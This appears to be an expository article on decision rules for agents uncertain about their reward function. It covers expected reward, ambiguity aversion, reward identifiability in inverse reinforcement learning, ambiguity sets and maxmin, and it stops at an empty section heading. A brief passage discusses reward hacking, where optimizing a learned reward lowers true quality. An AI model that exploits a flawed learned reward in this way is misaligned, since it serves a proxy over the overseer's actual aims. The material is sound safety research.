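# Decision criteria for an agent that is uncertain about its reward function: maxmin, alpha-maxmin, CVaR and their rivals

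## The decision problem: acting when the reward function is uncertain

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can reach, or to each action it can take there. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent tries to maximize the total of these numbers over time. Textbook problems assume the agent has the right reward function, but in practice a person has to supply it by writing it down, demonstrating the task or judging the agent's outputs, and this evidence usually fits many reward functions. A decision criterion for reward uncertainty is a rule for choosing actions without knowing which reward function is right. Most of these criteria were first developed for other purposes. Economists and statisticians devised several around 1950 for people facing unknown odds, and finance later contributed conditional value at risk (CVaR).

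*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot that reaches a target quickly and keeps off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt and writes a reward function that works well there. She doesn't anticipate that the robot might meet lava, which it later does. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same driving in her tests as one that ignores lava, so the tests don't determine which of the two she wants.

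### Policies, hypotheses and values

The *overseer*, Alice in the story, is the person or group whose objective the agent ought to serve. A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every situation. A *reward hypothesis* r is one reward function that the overseer might have, given the evidence. The *value* V(π, r) is the total reward that π earns on average if r is the true reward function, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ per time step. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the reward hypotheses after seeing the evidence.

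V(π, r) already averages over chance. A policy worth 10 under some hypothesis about the reward may earn exactly 10 every time, or it may earn 0 or 20 with equal probability. V doesn't account for uncertainty about which r is true. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the standard terms *aleatoric* risk for risk from chance in the world and *epistemic* risk for risk from the agent's ignorance about the reward. Some methods for learning from demonstrations copy a cautious demonstrator's attitude to aleatoric risk, but Brown and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt those methods to epistemic risk.

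### A running example

Suppose three hypotheses about the reward function, r1, r2 and r3, remain consistent with the evidence, with posterior probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent has three policies. One of these, the bold policy, might be a short cut across ground the overseer never thought about, and r3 might be the hypothesis under which that ground is lava.

| Policy | r1 (0.6) | r2 (0.3) | r3 (0.1) | Expected value |
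|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 4 | −20 | 5.2 |
| Moderate | 6 | 3 | −4 | 4.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column weights each value by its probability; for the bold policy it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore takes the bold policy. (The sum makes sense only if a point under r1 is worth as much as a point under r3, which is a real assumption.)

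Repeating a policy averages out bad luck but doesn't make a mistake about the goal any less likely. If the agent ran the bold policy a hundred times, and each run were an independent lottery that paid 10, 4 or −20 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total would be near 520, with a standard deviation of about 88, and an overall loss would be very unlikely. But the overseer has one objective, which stays the same from run to run. Unless the agent discovers that objective along the way, the total is 1,000, 400 or −2,000 with those same probabilities.

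### Why expected reward makes the uncertainty vanish

Expected reward has a property that is slightly startling at first sight. Let u(π) be the list of how often π takes each action in each situation, with later visits discounted, and write r as a list of rewards in the same order. The value of a policy is then the frequencies times the rewards, summed, and the expectation passes straight through the sum:

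V(π, r) = u(π) · r

E[V(π, r)] = u(π) · E[r] = V(π, r̄), where r̄ = E[r] is the posterior mean reward.

So the policy with the highest expected value is the best policy for r̄, and the agent acts as if it were certain that r̄ was the overseer's reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for an agent that infers an expert's rewards from the expert's behaviour. Their proof starts from the Bellman equations, which relate the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it. For a fixed policy, these equations make value a linear function of the rewards, and the rest of the proof is the step above.

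The proof requires u(π) to be the same under every hypothesis. Suppose the overseer would shout "stop" if r3 were true and stay silent otherwise. What the agent observes next, and therefore how often it takes each action, would then depend on r, so we could no longer take u(π) outside the expectation. The result in this simple form is therefore exact if the agent can learn nothing more about r, and fails otherwise.

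The agent takes r3 into account, since the −20 lowers the bold policy's expected value by 2 points, but it ignores the spread of values beyond its effect on the mean. If the bold policy's values changed from 10, 4 and −20 to 110, 4 and −620, the expected value would still be 5.2 (66 + 1.2 − 62). The agent would make the same choice even though the disaster is about thirty times larger, because the increase from 10 to 110 offsets it once both are weighted by probability. The agent is also maximizing r̄, a blend of the three reward functions that may not match the reward function of any overseer on the list.

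Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out what the robot does not know about Alice's reward function, and they observe that a planner that maximises expected reward would discard that information. Brown and colleagues give a small example in which a factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. The cost of neglecting a machine is uncertain, with a low average but a tail that grows as the machine gets older. The policy that maximises expected reward never replaces any parts.

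There is a serious argument that this is not a mistake. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. These numbers already reflect any dislike of gambling the person has. If the rewards in the table are numbers of this kind, an agent that adds further caution counts the overseer's caution twice.

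The argument is valid, but it requires two things that reward learning often doesn't provide. The first is a common scale for rewards. The theorem applies to gambles that one person evaluates with one utility function, whereas each column of the table comes from a different possible reward function, and the axioms alone don't determine how to convert rewards in one column into rewards in another. The second is a known set of probabilities. In the example, the choice depends heavily on the 0.1 probability assigned to r3. If that probability is p instead, and r1 remains twice as likely as r2, the bold policy's expected reward exceeds the moderate policy's by 3 − 19p, so the bold policy is better only while p is below 3/19, or about 0.158. Above 0.556, even the moderate policy is worse than doing nothing. If the agent can justify only a range for p, such as 0.05 to 0.25, expected reward doesn't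 settle the choice until somebody picks a value.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. Both are unsure what their overseers want, but a wrong guess about the floor pattern does little harm, so maximizing the mean reward may well be good enough for the vacuuming robot.

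### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the probabilities are known, and of *ambiguity* when the evidence does not fix a single probability distribution, as when the 0.1 itself is in doubt. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) introduced the term *ambiguity* and the example that made the distinction hard to dismiss.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player chooses between bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn.

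| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| a2 | $0 | $100 | $0 | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| a3 | $100 | $0 | $100 | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| a4 | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

In experiments, most people prefer a1 to a2 and a4 to a3 (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*). No assignment of probabilities to the colors fits both choices. Preferring a1 to a2 implies thinking red is more likely than black, while preferring a4 to a3 implies the opposite, since a3 and a4 both pay on yellow. These choices also violate Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which, if two bets pay the same in some event, the size of that common payment should not affect the choice between them.

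Ellsberg's other example uses two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and the other holds exactly 50 of each. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the second urn. If their choices reflected probabilities, red and black would each have a probability below one half in the first urn, which is impossible because the two must sum to one.

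Ellsberg argued that in some situations many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform" to Savage's postulates, and that their behaviour is deliberate and orderly rather than mistaken. Savage himself violated the postulates when Ellsberg put the problem to him in 1958.

Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, replied by comparing two packages of bets, each settled by a fair coin. The first gives a1 on heads and a4 on tails, and the second gives a2 on heads and a3 on tails. Anyone with the usual preferences should prefer the first package, since it gives the better bet whichever way the coin lands. Yet whatever ball is drawn, each package wins with probability one half. Ellsberg answered that either the coin changes the problem or the preference for the first package was never compelling. The dispute is still open, and it matters for machines because they can also randomize their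 choices.

*Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. It is separate from risk aversion, as the two-urn case shows, because the prizes are identical and only the evidence about the odds differs. As Machina and Siniscalchi point out, Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between "risk" and "uncertainty" was about whether objective probabilities exist, and he believed that people without them form estimates and act on those as on any other probability. Textbooks often misread him as the source of the distinction behind ambiguity aversion.

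Having a posterior does not guarantee that an agent faces only risk, because its probabilities depend on the prior it started with. Ramachandran and Amir list several priors over rewards, including uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian ones, and suggest different priors for different kinds of task. The same evidence can give a different posterior from each. An agent that wants to account for this can use an *ambiguity set*, which contains the reward hypotheses, or the probability distributions over them, that it is not prepared to rule out.

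That leaves two separate reasons to depart from expected reward. An agent may trust its probability of 0.1 and still refuse a one-in-ten chance of −20, or it may accept averaging but doubt the 0.1. People who argue about cautious agents often have only one of these reasons in mind, and a rule that addresses one need not address the other.

### Dominance and monotone rules

Some comparisons require no view on either matter. Policy π *dominates* policy π′ if it is at least as good under every hypothesis, so that V(π, r) ≥ V(π′, r) for every r. Add to the example a clumsy policy that earns 5, 3 and −5. The moderate policy, which earns 6, 3 and −4, dominates it, so the clumsy policy is never better, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the hypotheses. None of the original three policies dominates another. The bold policy is the best under r1 and r2 but the worst under r3, and doing nothing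 beats the other two only under r3. The agent needs a further rule to choose among these three because dominance does not rank them.

A *monotone* rule never gives a policy a lower score than another policy that it dominates. One popular cautious rule, which subtracts half the variance across hypotheses from the expected value, is not monotone. Under this rule, doing nothing scores 0. A policy that earns 10 under r1 and 0 under r2 and r3 dominates doing nothing, but its expected value is 6 and its variance is 24, so it scores 6 − 12 = −6 and the agent rejects it. This happens because variance penalizes outcomes above the mean as well as those below it.

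Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe penalising variance, but their planner uses a worst case, which they try in two forms. The first scores a route by its total reward under the single worst hypothesis. This is monotone, meaning that it never ranks a route above one that earns more under every hypothesis. The second takes the worst hypothesis separately at each step and adds up the results, which can violate monotonicity. Suppose a two-step route earns 5 and then −5 under one hypothesis, and −5 and then 5 under another. Its total is 0 under both. A detour that earns −1 under both is worse, but the step-by-step method chooses it because it scores the route at −10 and the detour at −1. In their gridworld tests, the step-by-step form was nonetheless the more robust of the two, which they attribute to their rough sampling of the posterior.

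A monotone rule can still give a policy the same score as one that dominates it. A rule that scores policies only by their lowest value gives the free gain a 0, the same as doing nothing, so an agent that breaks ties carelessly could pass up the gain. An easy fix is to check tied policies for dominance.

### Notation

Six letters recur in the rules for acting under reward uncertainty, and each has one meaning here.

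| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| α | weight on the worst case | in alpha-maxmin, a rule that blends a policy's worst and best cases, the share of the worst; the best gets 1 − α |
| q | tail fraction | conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average value over the worst q of the posterior |
| λ | weight on the mean | the share of expected value in a rule that mixes it with CVaR |
| ε | contamination share | the weight that an ambiguity set leaves free for arbitrary distributions around a central posterior |
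| θ | price of distortion | what an imagined adversary pays for moving probability away from the posterior; a low θ means strong caution |
| β | KL coefficient | the strength of the penalty that keeps a trained language model close to its starting model |

The meaning of α, in particular, varies across the original papers. In Brown and colleagues it is the confidence level of CVaR, so their α = 0.95 is q = 0.05 here and their 0.99 is q = 0.01. In Ramachandran and Amir it measures confidence in the expert's ability to choose good actions, which is unrelated to caution. Alpha-maxmin descends from Leonid Hurwicz's 1951 criterion, but Hurwicz at least once put α on the *best* case, so his α = 0 is the full pessimism that α = 1 denotes here. The meaning of β also varies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it for how close to optimal they take the designer to be, and Brown and colleagues use it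 for a similar setting in their model of the demonstrator.

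## How an agent comes to have a set of reward hypotheses

The running example took its three reward hypotheses and their probabilities as given. A real agent has to infer both from evidence about the overseer and assumptions about how the overseer produced that evidence. The agent cannot test some of these assumptions, however much data it has.

### Demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In the Bayesian version due to Ramachandran and Amir, the agent starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on an expert's actions. The main ingredient is Q*(s, a, r), the total reward the expert would collect under r by taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards. The expert is more likely to take actions with a higher Q*. In the normalised form that *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019)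 gives,

P(a | s, r) = exp(c · Q*(s, a, r)) / Σ_b exp(c · Q*(s, b, r))

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and c expresses confidence in the expert's competence. At c = 0 the expert acts at random, and as c grows the expert almost always picks the best action. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert sticks to one policy, so the probabilities of separate actions multiply. The posterior of r is then proportional to its prior times this product.

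The choice of c matters a lot. Suppose the expert chooses between two actions, and the chosen action is 2 points better than the other under one hypothesis and 2 points worse under a second. The observation favours the first hypothesis by a factor of exp(2c), which is about 7.4 for c = 1 and only 1.2 for c = 0.1.

The posterior usually can't be written out in full, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. At each step, their algorithm, PolicyWalk, proposes a small change to the current reward function and accepts it with a probability that depends on how probable the new function is under the posterior compared with the current one. Finding the best policy from scratch at every step would take a lot of computation, so PolicyWalk keeps the current policy and revises it only when the new rewards make some other action better. The result is a list of reward functions in which more probable ones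 appear more often, and a decision rule can use that list directly. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) notes that such methods have mostly handled small problems with a few hand-crafted features, and uses preferences to handle problems with visual input.

### Proxy rewards and comparisons

A reward function that the overseer writes by hand is evidence too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a *proxy* and assume that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the training environment:

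P(proxy | r) = exp(c · V(π_proxy, r)) / Z(r)

Here π_proxy is the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and c now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(r) is the sum of the same expression over every proxy the designer could have written. Computing it requires solving a planning problem for each proxy, so the agent needs an approximation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two. In one, the agent acts as if it had seen c demonstrations of the proxy's training behaviour and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

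*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy reward function for each of several environments and combines the proxies into one posterior over reward functions. The agent then plans with the posterior mean.

The third common kind of evidence is a comparison, in which the overseer looks at two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is

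P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Developers of language models normally fit a single reward function to such data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) criticises this because the fitted model gives one deterministic score with no indication of its uncertainty. Getting a set of hypotheses takes extra work, such as computing a posterior or training an ensemble of models. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, since adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scores each policy by its gain over a fixed reference policy.

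### Why data leave the reward open

Even unlimited demonstrations from a flawless expert would not single out one reward function. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any expert. A less trivial case is *potential shaping*, which assigns each situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. When the discounted rewards along a path are summed, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting situation. The agent's actions don't affect that term, so the same behaviour remains optimal.

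*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that this is essentially the only freedom left if the expert chooses by a softmax rule like the one above and the environment and discount factor are known. That freedom is still large. A formula in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) implies that one can assign any value to each situation at each time step before the last, and exactly one reward function will have those values and produce the observed behaviour.

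This ambiguity about the reward does little harm if the agent acts in the same environment as the expert. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that data from a softmax expert determine how all policies rank in that environment. Data from a perfectly optimal expert can show which policies are best but, outside trivial environments, not how the others rank. This is a problem for a cautious agent, which may want a policy that is not the best under any of its hypotheses, such as the moderate policy in the running example.

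The ambiguity becomes dangerous when conditions change. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal chance. A reward of 2 in both places has the same average as a reward of 104 in one and −100 in the other, so the expert behaves identically under either. If the chances shift to 0.4 and 0.6, the first reward function still averages 2, but the second averages −18.4. Skalse and Abate show that after any change in the dynamics, however small, reward functions that were previously indistinguishable can differ as much as their measure permits. A change in the discount factor has the same effect in all but trivial environments. Watching experts in several environments helps, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different dynamics guarantee that the learned reward transfers to new environments, even if the true reward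 remains undetermined.

These results assume that the expert discounts the future exponentially, but people often don't. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that under other forms of discounting, behaviour generally isn't enough to identify even the correct optimal policy.

In the running example, suppose r1 and r3 agree everywhere the overseer has driven and differ only about the short cut. Every demonstration is then equally likely under both. If the prior odds of r1, r2 and r3 are 6 : 6 : 1 and the demonstrations are half as likely under r2 as under r1 and r3, the posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A thousand more demonstrations on familiar ground could eliminate r2, but r1 would still be six times as likely as r3, because that ratio comes entirely from the prior.

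### A reward and its negative

So far we have assumed that the expert is competent, or incompetent in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function r and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. They assume the agent knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly, so it has nothing more to observe. The agent has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

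Every reward function r can fit the observed policy perfectly, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that policy whatever reward it receives. A more troubling case is that the reversed reward, −r, can also fit. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −r yields the same policy as p applied to r. If Alice keeps off the grass, she may dislike grass and drive well, or she may love grass and reliably pick the worst route by her own preferences.

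Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not settle this. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and flipping both signs adds almost nothing to that length. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person wants exactly what they do at every moment. They conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than these, citing the messiness of human biases. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, so the argument requires a "reasonable" one. They conclude that an agent needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that observation alone cannot supply.

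The softmax formula contains such an assumption in the sign of c. In a one-step choice only the product of c and the reward matters, so a positive c with r and a negative c with −r predict the same behaviour. Few people would propose a negative c for someone's whole life, but the sign is much less obvious for addiction or procrastination. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes attempts to learn how people err from tasks with known rewards. In one, researchers judged drivers' expertise on the premise that hitting obstacles is undesirable. That premise is reasonable, but it is still an assumption, as is the idea that the same people err in the same way elsewhere.

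Comparison data have a similar problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of preferring A to B as a default plus an attention factor times the difference in reward. Suppose the overseer prefers A about 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). With full attention, this fits either a reward difference of 1 and no default, or a reward difference of −1 and a default of 2 in A's favour. Any reward function fits if the defaults are free to adjust, so neither a prior nor more data of the same kind can recover the reward without some restriction on defaults and attention.

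If the set contains both r and −r, no policy has a worst case above zero, because value is linear in the reward and so V(π, −r) = −V(π, r). A policy that earns 10 under r, for example, earns −10 under −r. A policy whose worst case is zero therefore can't be beaten on worst case, however well the alternatives do under r. Suppose the agent rules out r3, which leaves the bold policy earning at least 4. Adding −r1 to the set drops the bold policy's worst case to −10 and the moderate policy's to −6, so doing nothing has the best worst case.

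Expected reward does no better if r and −r are the only hypotheses and are equally probable, because the mean reward is then zero and all policies tie. Regret, the value lost by not choosing the best policy, also has a lower bound in the worst case. Let M and m be the values of the best and worst policies under r. A policy worth V under r has regret M − V if r is true and V − m if −r is true. These add up to M − m, so the larger is at least (M − m)/2. Armstrong and Mindermann quote a general version of this bound, by Everitt and colleagues (2017), for an agent that knows nothing about the reward.

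### How wide to make the set

An agent that rules out no reward hypotheses therefore has no useful basis for choosing, so someone has to decide which hypotheses to exclude. The table compares four ways to do this. All logarithms are natural, and the last column gives the running example.

| Boundary | What the set contains | What happens to r3 |
|---|---|---|
| Credible region | the most probable hypotheses, up to a total posterior probability of 1 − δ | out at 90%, in at 95% |
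| Likelihood cut-off | hypotheses whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the best | in for every ζ |
| ε-contamination | distributions (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the posterior and Q is free | probability from 0.09 to 0.19 at ε = 0.1 |
| Divergence ball | distributions within a distance ρ of P, for instance in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | probability from about 0.03 to 0.19 at ρ = 0.037 |

The first two produce sets of reward functions, and these sets can differ sharply. A 90% credible region keeps r1 and r2 but drops r3, the lava hypothesis, because its prior was low. A likelihood cut-off ignores the prior. With ζ below 0.69, it drops r2, which makes the data half as likely as r1 does, and keeps r3, which makes the data as likely as r1 does. If the concern is terrain that the overseer never thought about, the cut-off seems safer, though it also keeps every far-fetched hypothesis about that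 terrain.

The last two produce sets of probability distributions. Under ε-contamination, the free part Q can put all its weight on one hypothesis, even one that the posterior P rules out. A KL ball can't include a distribution that gives weight to such a hypothesis, because its divergence from P would be infinite. Here too the width can decide the outcome. The bold policy loses its lead when the probability of r3 reaches 0.158. That probability can reach only 0.145 at ε = 0.05, but it can reach 0.19 at ε = 0.1.

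Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work without probabilities. They turn each piece of evidence into a constraint, so that a statement that A is at least as good as B removes every reward function that ranks B higher. The reward functions that satisfy every constraint form the *feasible set*. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the truth. They propose making the choice whose largest possible loss over the set is smallest. The size of that loss measures how uninformative the evidence is for the task, so a large loss gives the designer a reason to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. The constraints still depend on judgement, such as whether to assume that an expert is exactly optimal or only within some chosen margin t of optimal, which gives a larger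 set.

The designer fixes all of these widths, with better evidence for some than for others. Theory offers some help with confidence regions, which resemble credible regions but need no prior. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) constructs one that contains the true reward parameters with probability at least 1 − δ under its assumptions. How small δ should be depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) uses a tolerance instead of assuming a model of the overseer's choices. A tolerance that is too small may exclude every reward function, and if it is too large the comparisons barely narrow the set. Some designers instead admit every reward function whose correlation with a proxy exceeds a threshold, which they must also choose.

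The data cannot directly determine ε and ρ, since both represent doubt about the model used to interpret the data. A designer could check how much the posterior changes under another defensible prior, or test the method on tasks with known rewards and count how often the set excludes the true reward. The results of such tests are informative only to the extent that those tasks resemble the real one.

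### When the true reward is missing

A worst-case guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the set. Suppose the true function is a fourth one, r4, under which the moderate policy earns −50. An agent that considers only r1, r2 and r3 computes that policy's lowest value as −4, however cautious it is about those three functions. A cautious policy might happen to do well under r4, but no rule computed on the set gives a reason to expect it.

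If the true reward function is not among the agent's hypotheses, more data may not help. Updating only moves probability among the hypotheses the agent already has, so it can become very sure of whichever wrong one fits the data best.

Sometimes the true reward is missing from the set because the reward model can't express it. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers reward models that take only the current observation as input. If a room looks the same whether or not the robot locked the door on its way in, no such model can reward locking the door.

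A wrong model of the overseer's behaviour can also exclude the true reward function. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors the common models tolerate. If the agent only needs to find the best policy, the softmax model works for any overseer who tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the agent needs to rank all policies, the softmax model tolerates only a wrong c. The model of a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error, and none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

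Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. One reason is that overseers with opposite rewards, r and −r, both act almost at random under the softmax model if they barely care about the outcome, so a tiny error in the observed behaviour is enough to confuse the two. This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, and strong preferences may be much easier to infer. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors, but also that better models reduce them.

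Leaving the true reward out of the set of hypotheses does more harm when the agent optimises. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the true utility as the learned reward plus an error term and points out that a good fit to the data guarantees little once an agent optimises the learned reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two possible outputs in which the learned reward looks predictive in training, yet optimising it lowers the rate of acceptable outputs. Using a set of hypotheses does not prevent this if they all share the same error.

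If the free part Q in ε-contamination ranges over every conceivable reward function, the agent goes back to maximising expected reward. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the agent acts for ever with discount factor γ. The worst reward function for any policy is then the one that gives −1 everywhere, under which every policy, including doing nothing, is worth −1/(1 − γ). The free part therefore lowers all scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

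## Maxmin expected utility

The maxmin rule scores each policy by the lowest value it might have and picks the policy with the highest score. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it between 1939 and 1950 for problems in which nobody knows the probabilities. Wald counted losses rather than gains, as Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, points out, so Wald minimised the largest loss and called the principle *minimax*. Applied to single reward hypotheses, the rule is:

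choose π to maximise min_r V(π, r)

In the running example, the lowest values are −20 for the bold policy, −4 for the moderate one and 0 for doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. The posterior doesn't affect this choice. If r3 had a probability of one in a million, the agent would still do nothing, as long as r3 stayed in the set.

The rule also leaves many ties. Nehama describes two people who want to meet at one of four places along a street. The first will go to one end or the other, depending on preferences that the second doesn't know. Whatever the second person does, the worst case is a missed meeting, so Wald's rule permits even waiting in the middle, where no meeting can happen. Comparing second-worst cases would break some ties, but the choice would then depend on how finely the hypotheses are divided. Suppose one policy earns 0 under hypothesis A and 5 under B, and another earns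 4 and 0. The worst cases tie, and the first policy wins the second comparison by 5 to 4. If A is split into two hypotheses, and each policy earns the same under both as it did under A, the first policy's values become 0, 0 and 5, and the other's become 4, 4 and 0. The second-worst values are now 0 and 4, so the other policy wins. Nehama breaks ties by the best case instead, and proves that no finer version of Wald's rule is monotone, ignores the names of the hypotheses and gives the same answer after such a split.

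### The Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem

Wald's rule can't use partial knowledge of the probabilities. *Maxmin expected utility* can. The agent takes a set C of probability distributions over the hypotheses and scores a policy by its lowest expected value over that set:

score(π) = min_{P ∈ C} Σ_r P(r) · V(π, r)

If C contains one distribution, this is expected reward. If C contains every distribution, it is Wald's rule.

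*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) shows which preferences the formula describes. Its theorem is about *acts*, which assign a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. For an agent that is unsure about its reward, we can read the states as reward hypotheses and an act as a policy's list of values, one per hypothesis. A *constant* act is worth the same in every state, as doing nothing is in the example. The mixture wf + (1 − w)g averages the acts f and g state by state, with 0 < w < 1. The symbols ≿, ≻ and ∼ mean "at least as good as", "better than" and "equally good".

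| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | f ≿ g or g ≿ f; if f ≿ g and g ≿ h, then f ≿ h | The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive |
| Certainty independence | f ≻ g if and only if wf + (1 − w)h ≻ wg + (1 − w)h, for every constant h | Mixing both acts with the same constant act never changes their order |
| Continuity | if f ≻ g ≻ h, then wf + (1 − w)h ≻ g and g ≻ vf + (1 − v)h for some weights w and v | No act is infinitely better or worse than another |
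| Monotonicity | if f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall |
| Uncertainty aversion | if f ∼ g, then wf + (1 − w)g ≿ f | A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either |
| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for some f and g | The agent is not indifferent to everything |

The theorem is that the first five axioms hold if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C such that f ≿ g exactly when the lowest expected utility of f over C is at least that of g. Adding non-degeneracy makes C unique. The function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

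The proof starts with constant acts, where certainty independence reduces to the ordinary independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so their theorem gives the utility function u. For any act f, let I(f) be the utility of the constant act that the agent finds equally good. Certainty independence also implies that I scales and shifts with an act's values, so doubling them all doubles I, and adding 3 to them all adds 3 to I. Uncertainty aversion gives I(f + g) ≥ I(f) + I(g). This follows directly if the agent finds f and g equally good. If it doesn't, we can add a constant to the worse act until it does, which adds the same constant to both sides of the inequality.

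A function with these properties must be a minimum of averages. For each act f, a theorem on separating convex sets guarantees a probability distribution whose average equals I at f and is at least I at every other act. Together, these distributions make up C. If the agent were always indifferent to mixing, the function I would be additive, and one distribution would be enough.

Standard expected utility needs a stronger independence axiom, in which h can be any act. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) explains why an agent might reject it. Let f be worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and let g be worth the reverse. An agent that knows nothing about the states is indifferent between f and g. Mixing each act half and half with f leaves f unchanged but turns g into a sure 0.5. The agent can reasonably prefer the sure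 0.5 to f while still being indifferent between f and g. Mixing with a constant act could not have this effect, because a constant act doesn't offset the variation in f or g between states.

The theorem gives limited support to reward learning because the set C comes from the agent's preferences and need not match any set that a designer builds from demonstrations or comparisons. It also requires the reward hypotheses to share a common scale, since without one no act counts as constant.

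### From unanimity to the worst case

Gilboa and colleagues give a second derivation, which starts from a set C of distributions that the agent regards as justified by evidence. If one policy has at least as high an expected utility as another under every distribution in C, the agent can defend that ranking to anybody who accepts the evidence. Gilboa and colleagues call this preference *objectively rational*. Often the ranking depends on which distribution is used, and the agent has to choose anyway. A choice is *subjectively rational* if nobody can convince the agent that it was wrong.

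Two conditions connect these ideas. *Consistency* requires the final ranking to respect every unanimous verdict. *Caution* requires the agent to rank a constant payoff at least as high as an uncertain policy, unless every distribution in the set C ranks the policy at least as high as the constant. Given the background axioms, these conditions hold exactly when the agent follows maxmin over the same set C that determines its unanimous verdicts. Caution implies uncertainty aversion, so it no longer has to be assumed.

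To see why, suppose a policy's lowest expected value over C is 2. The policy beats a sure 1.9 under every distribution in C, so by Consistency it ranks at least as high as a sure 1.9. Under some distribution in C its expected value is below 2.1, so by Caution it ranks no higher than a sure 2.1. The same argument works for numbers arbitrarily close to 2, so the policy's score must be 2.

All of maxmin's pessimism therefore comes from Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues call a much more demanding assumption than Consistency. Someone who finds maxmin too pessimistic can accept the unanimous rankings but reject Caution as the way to complete them.

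### The example with a set of distributions

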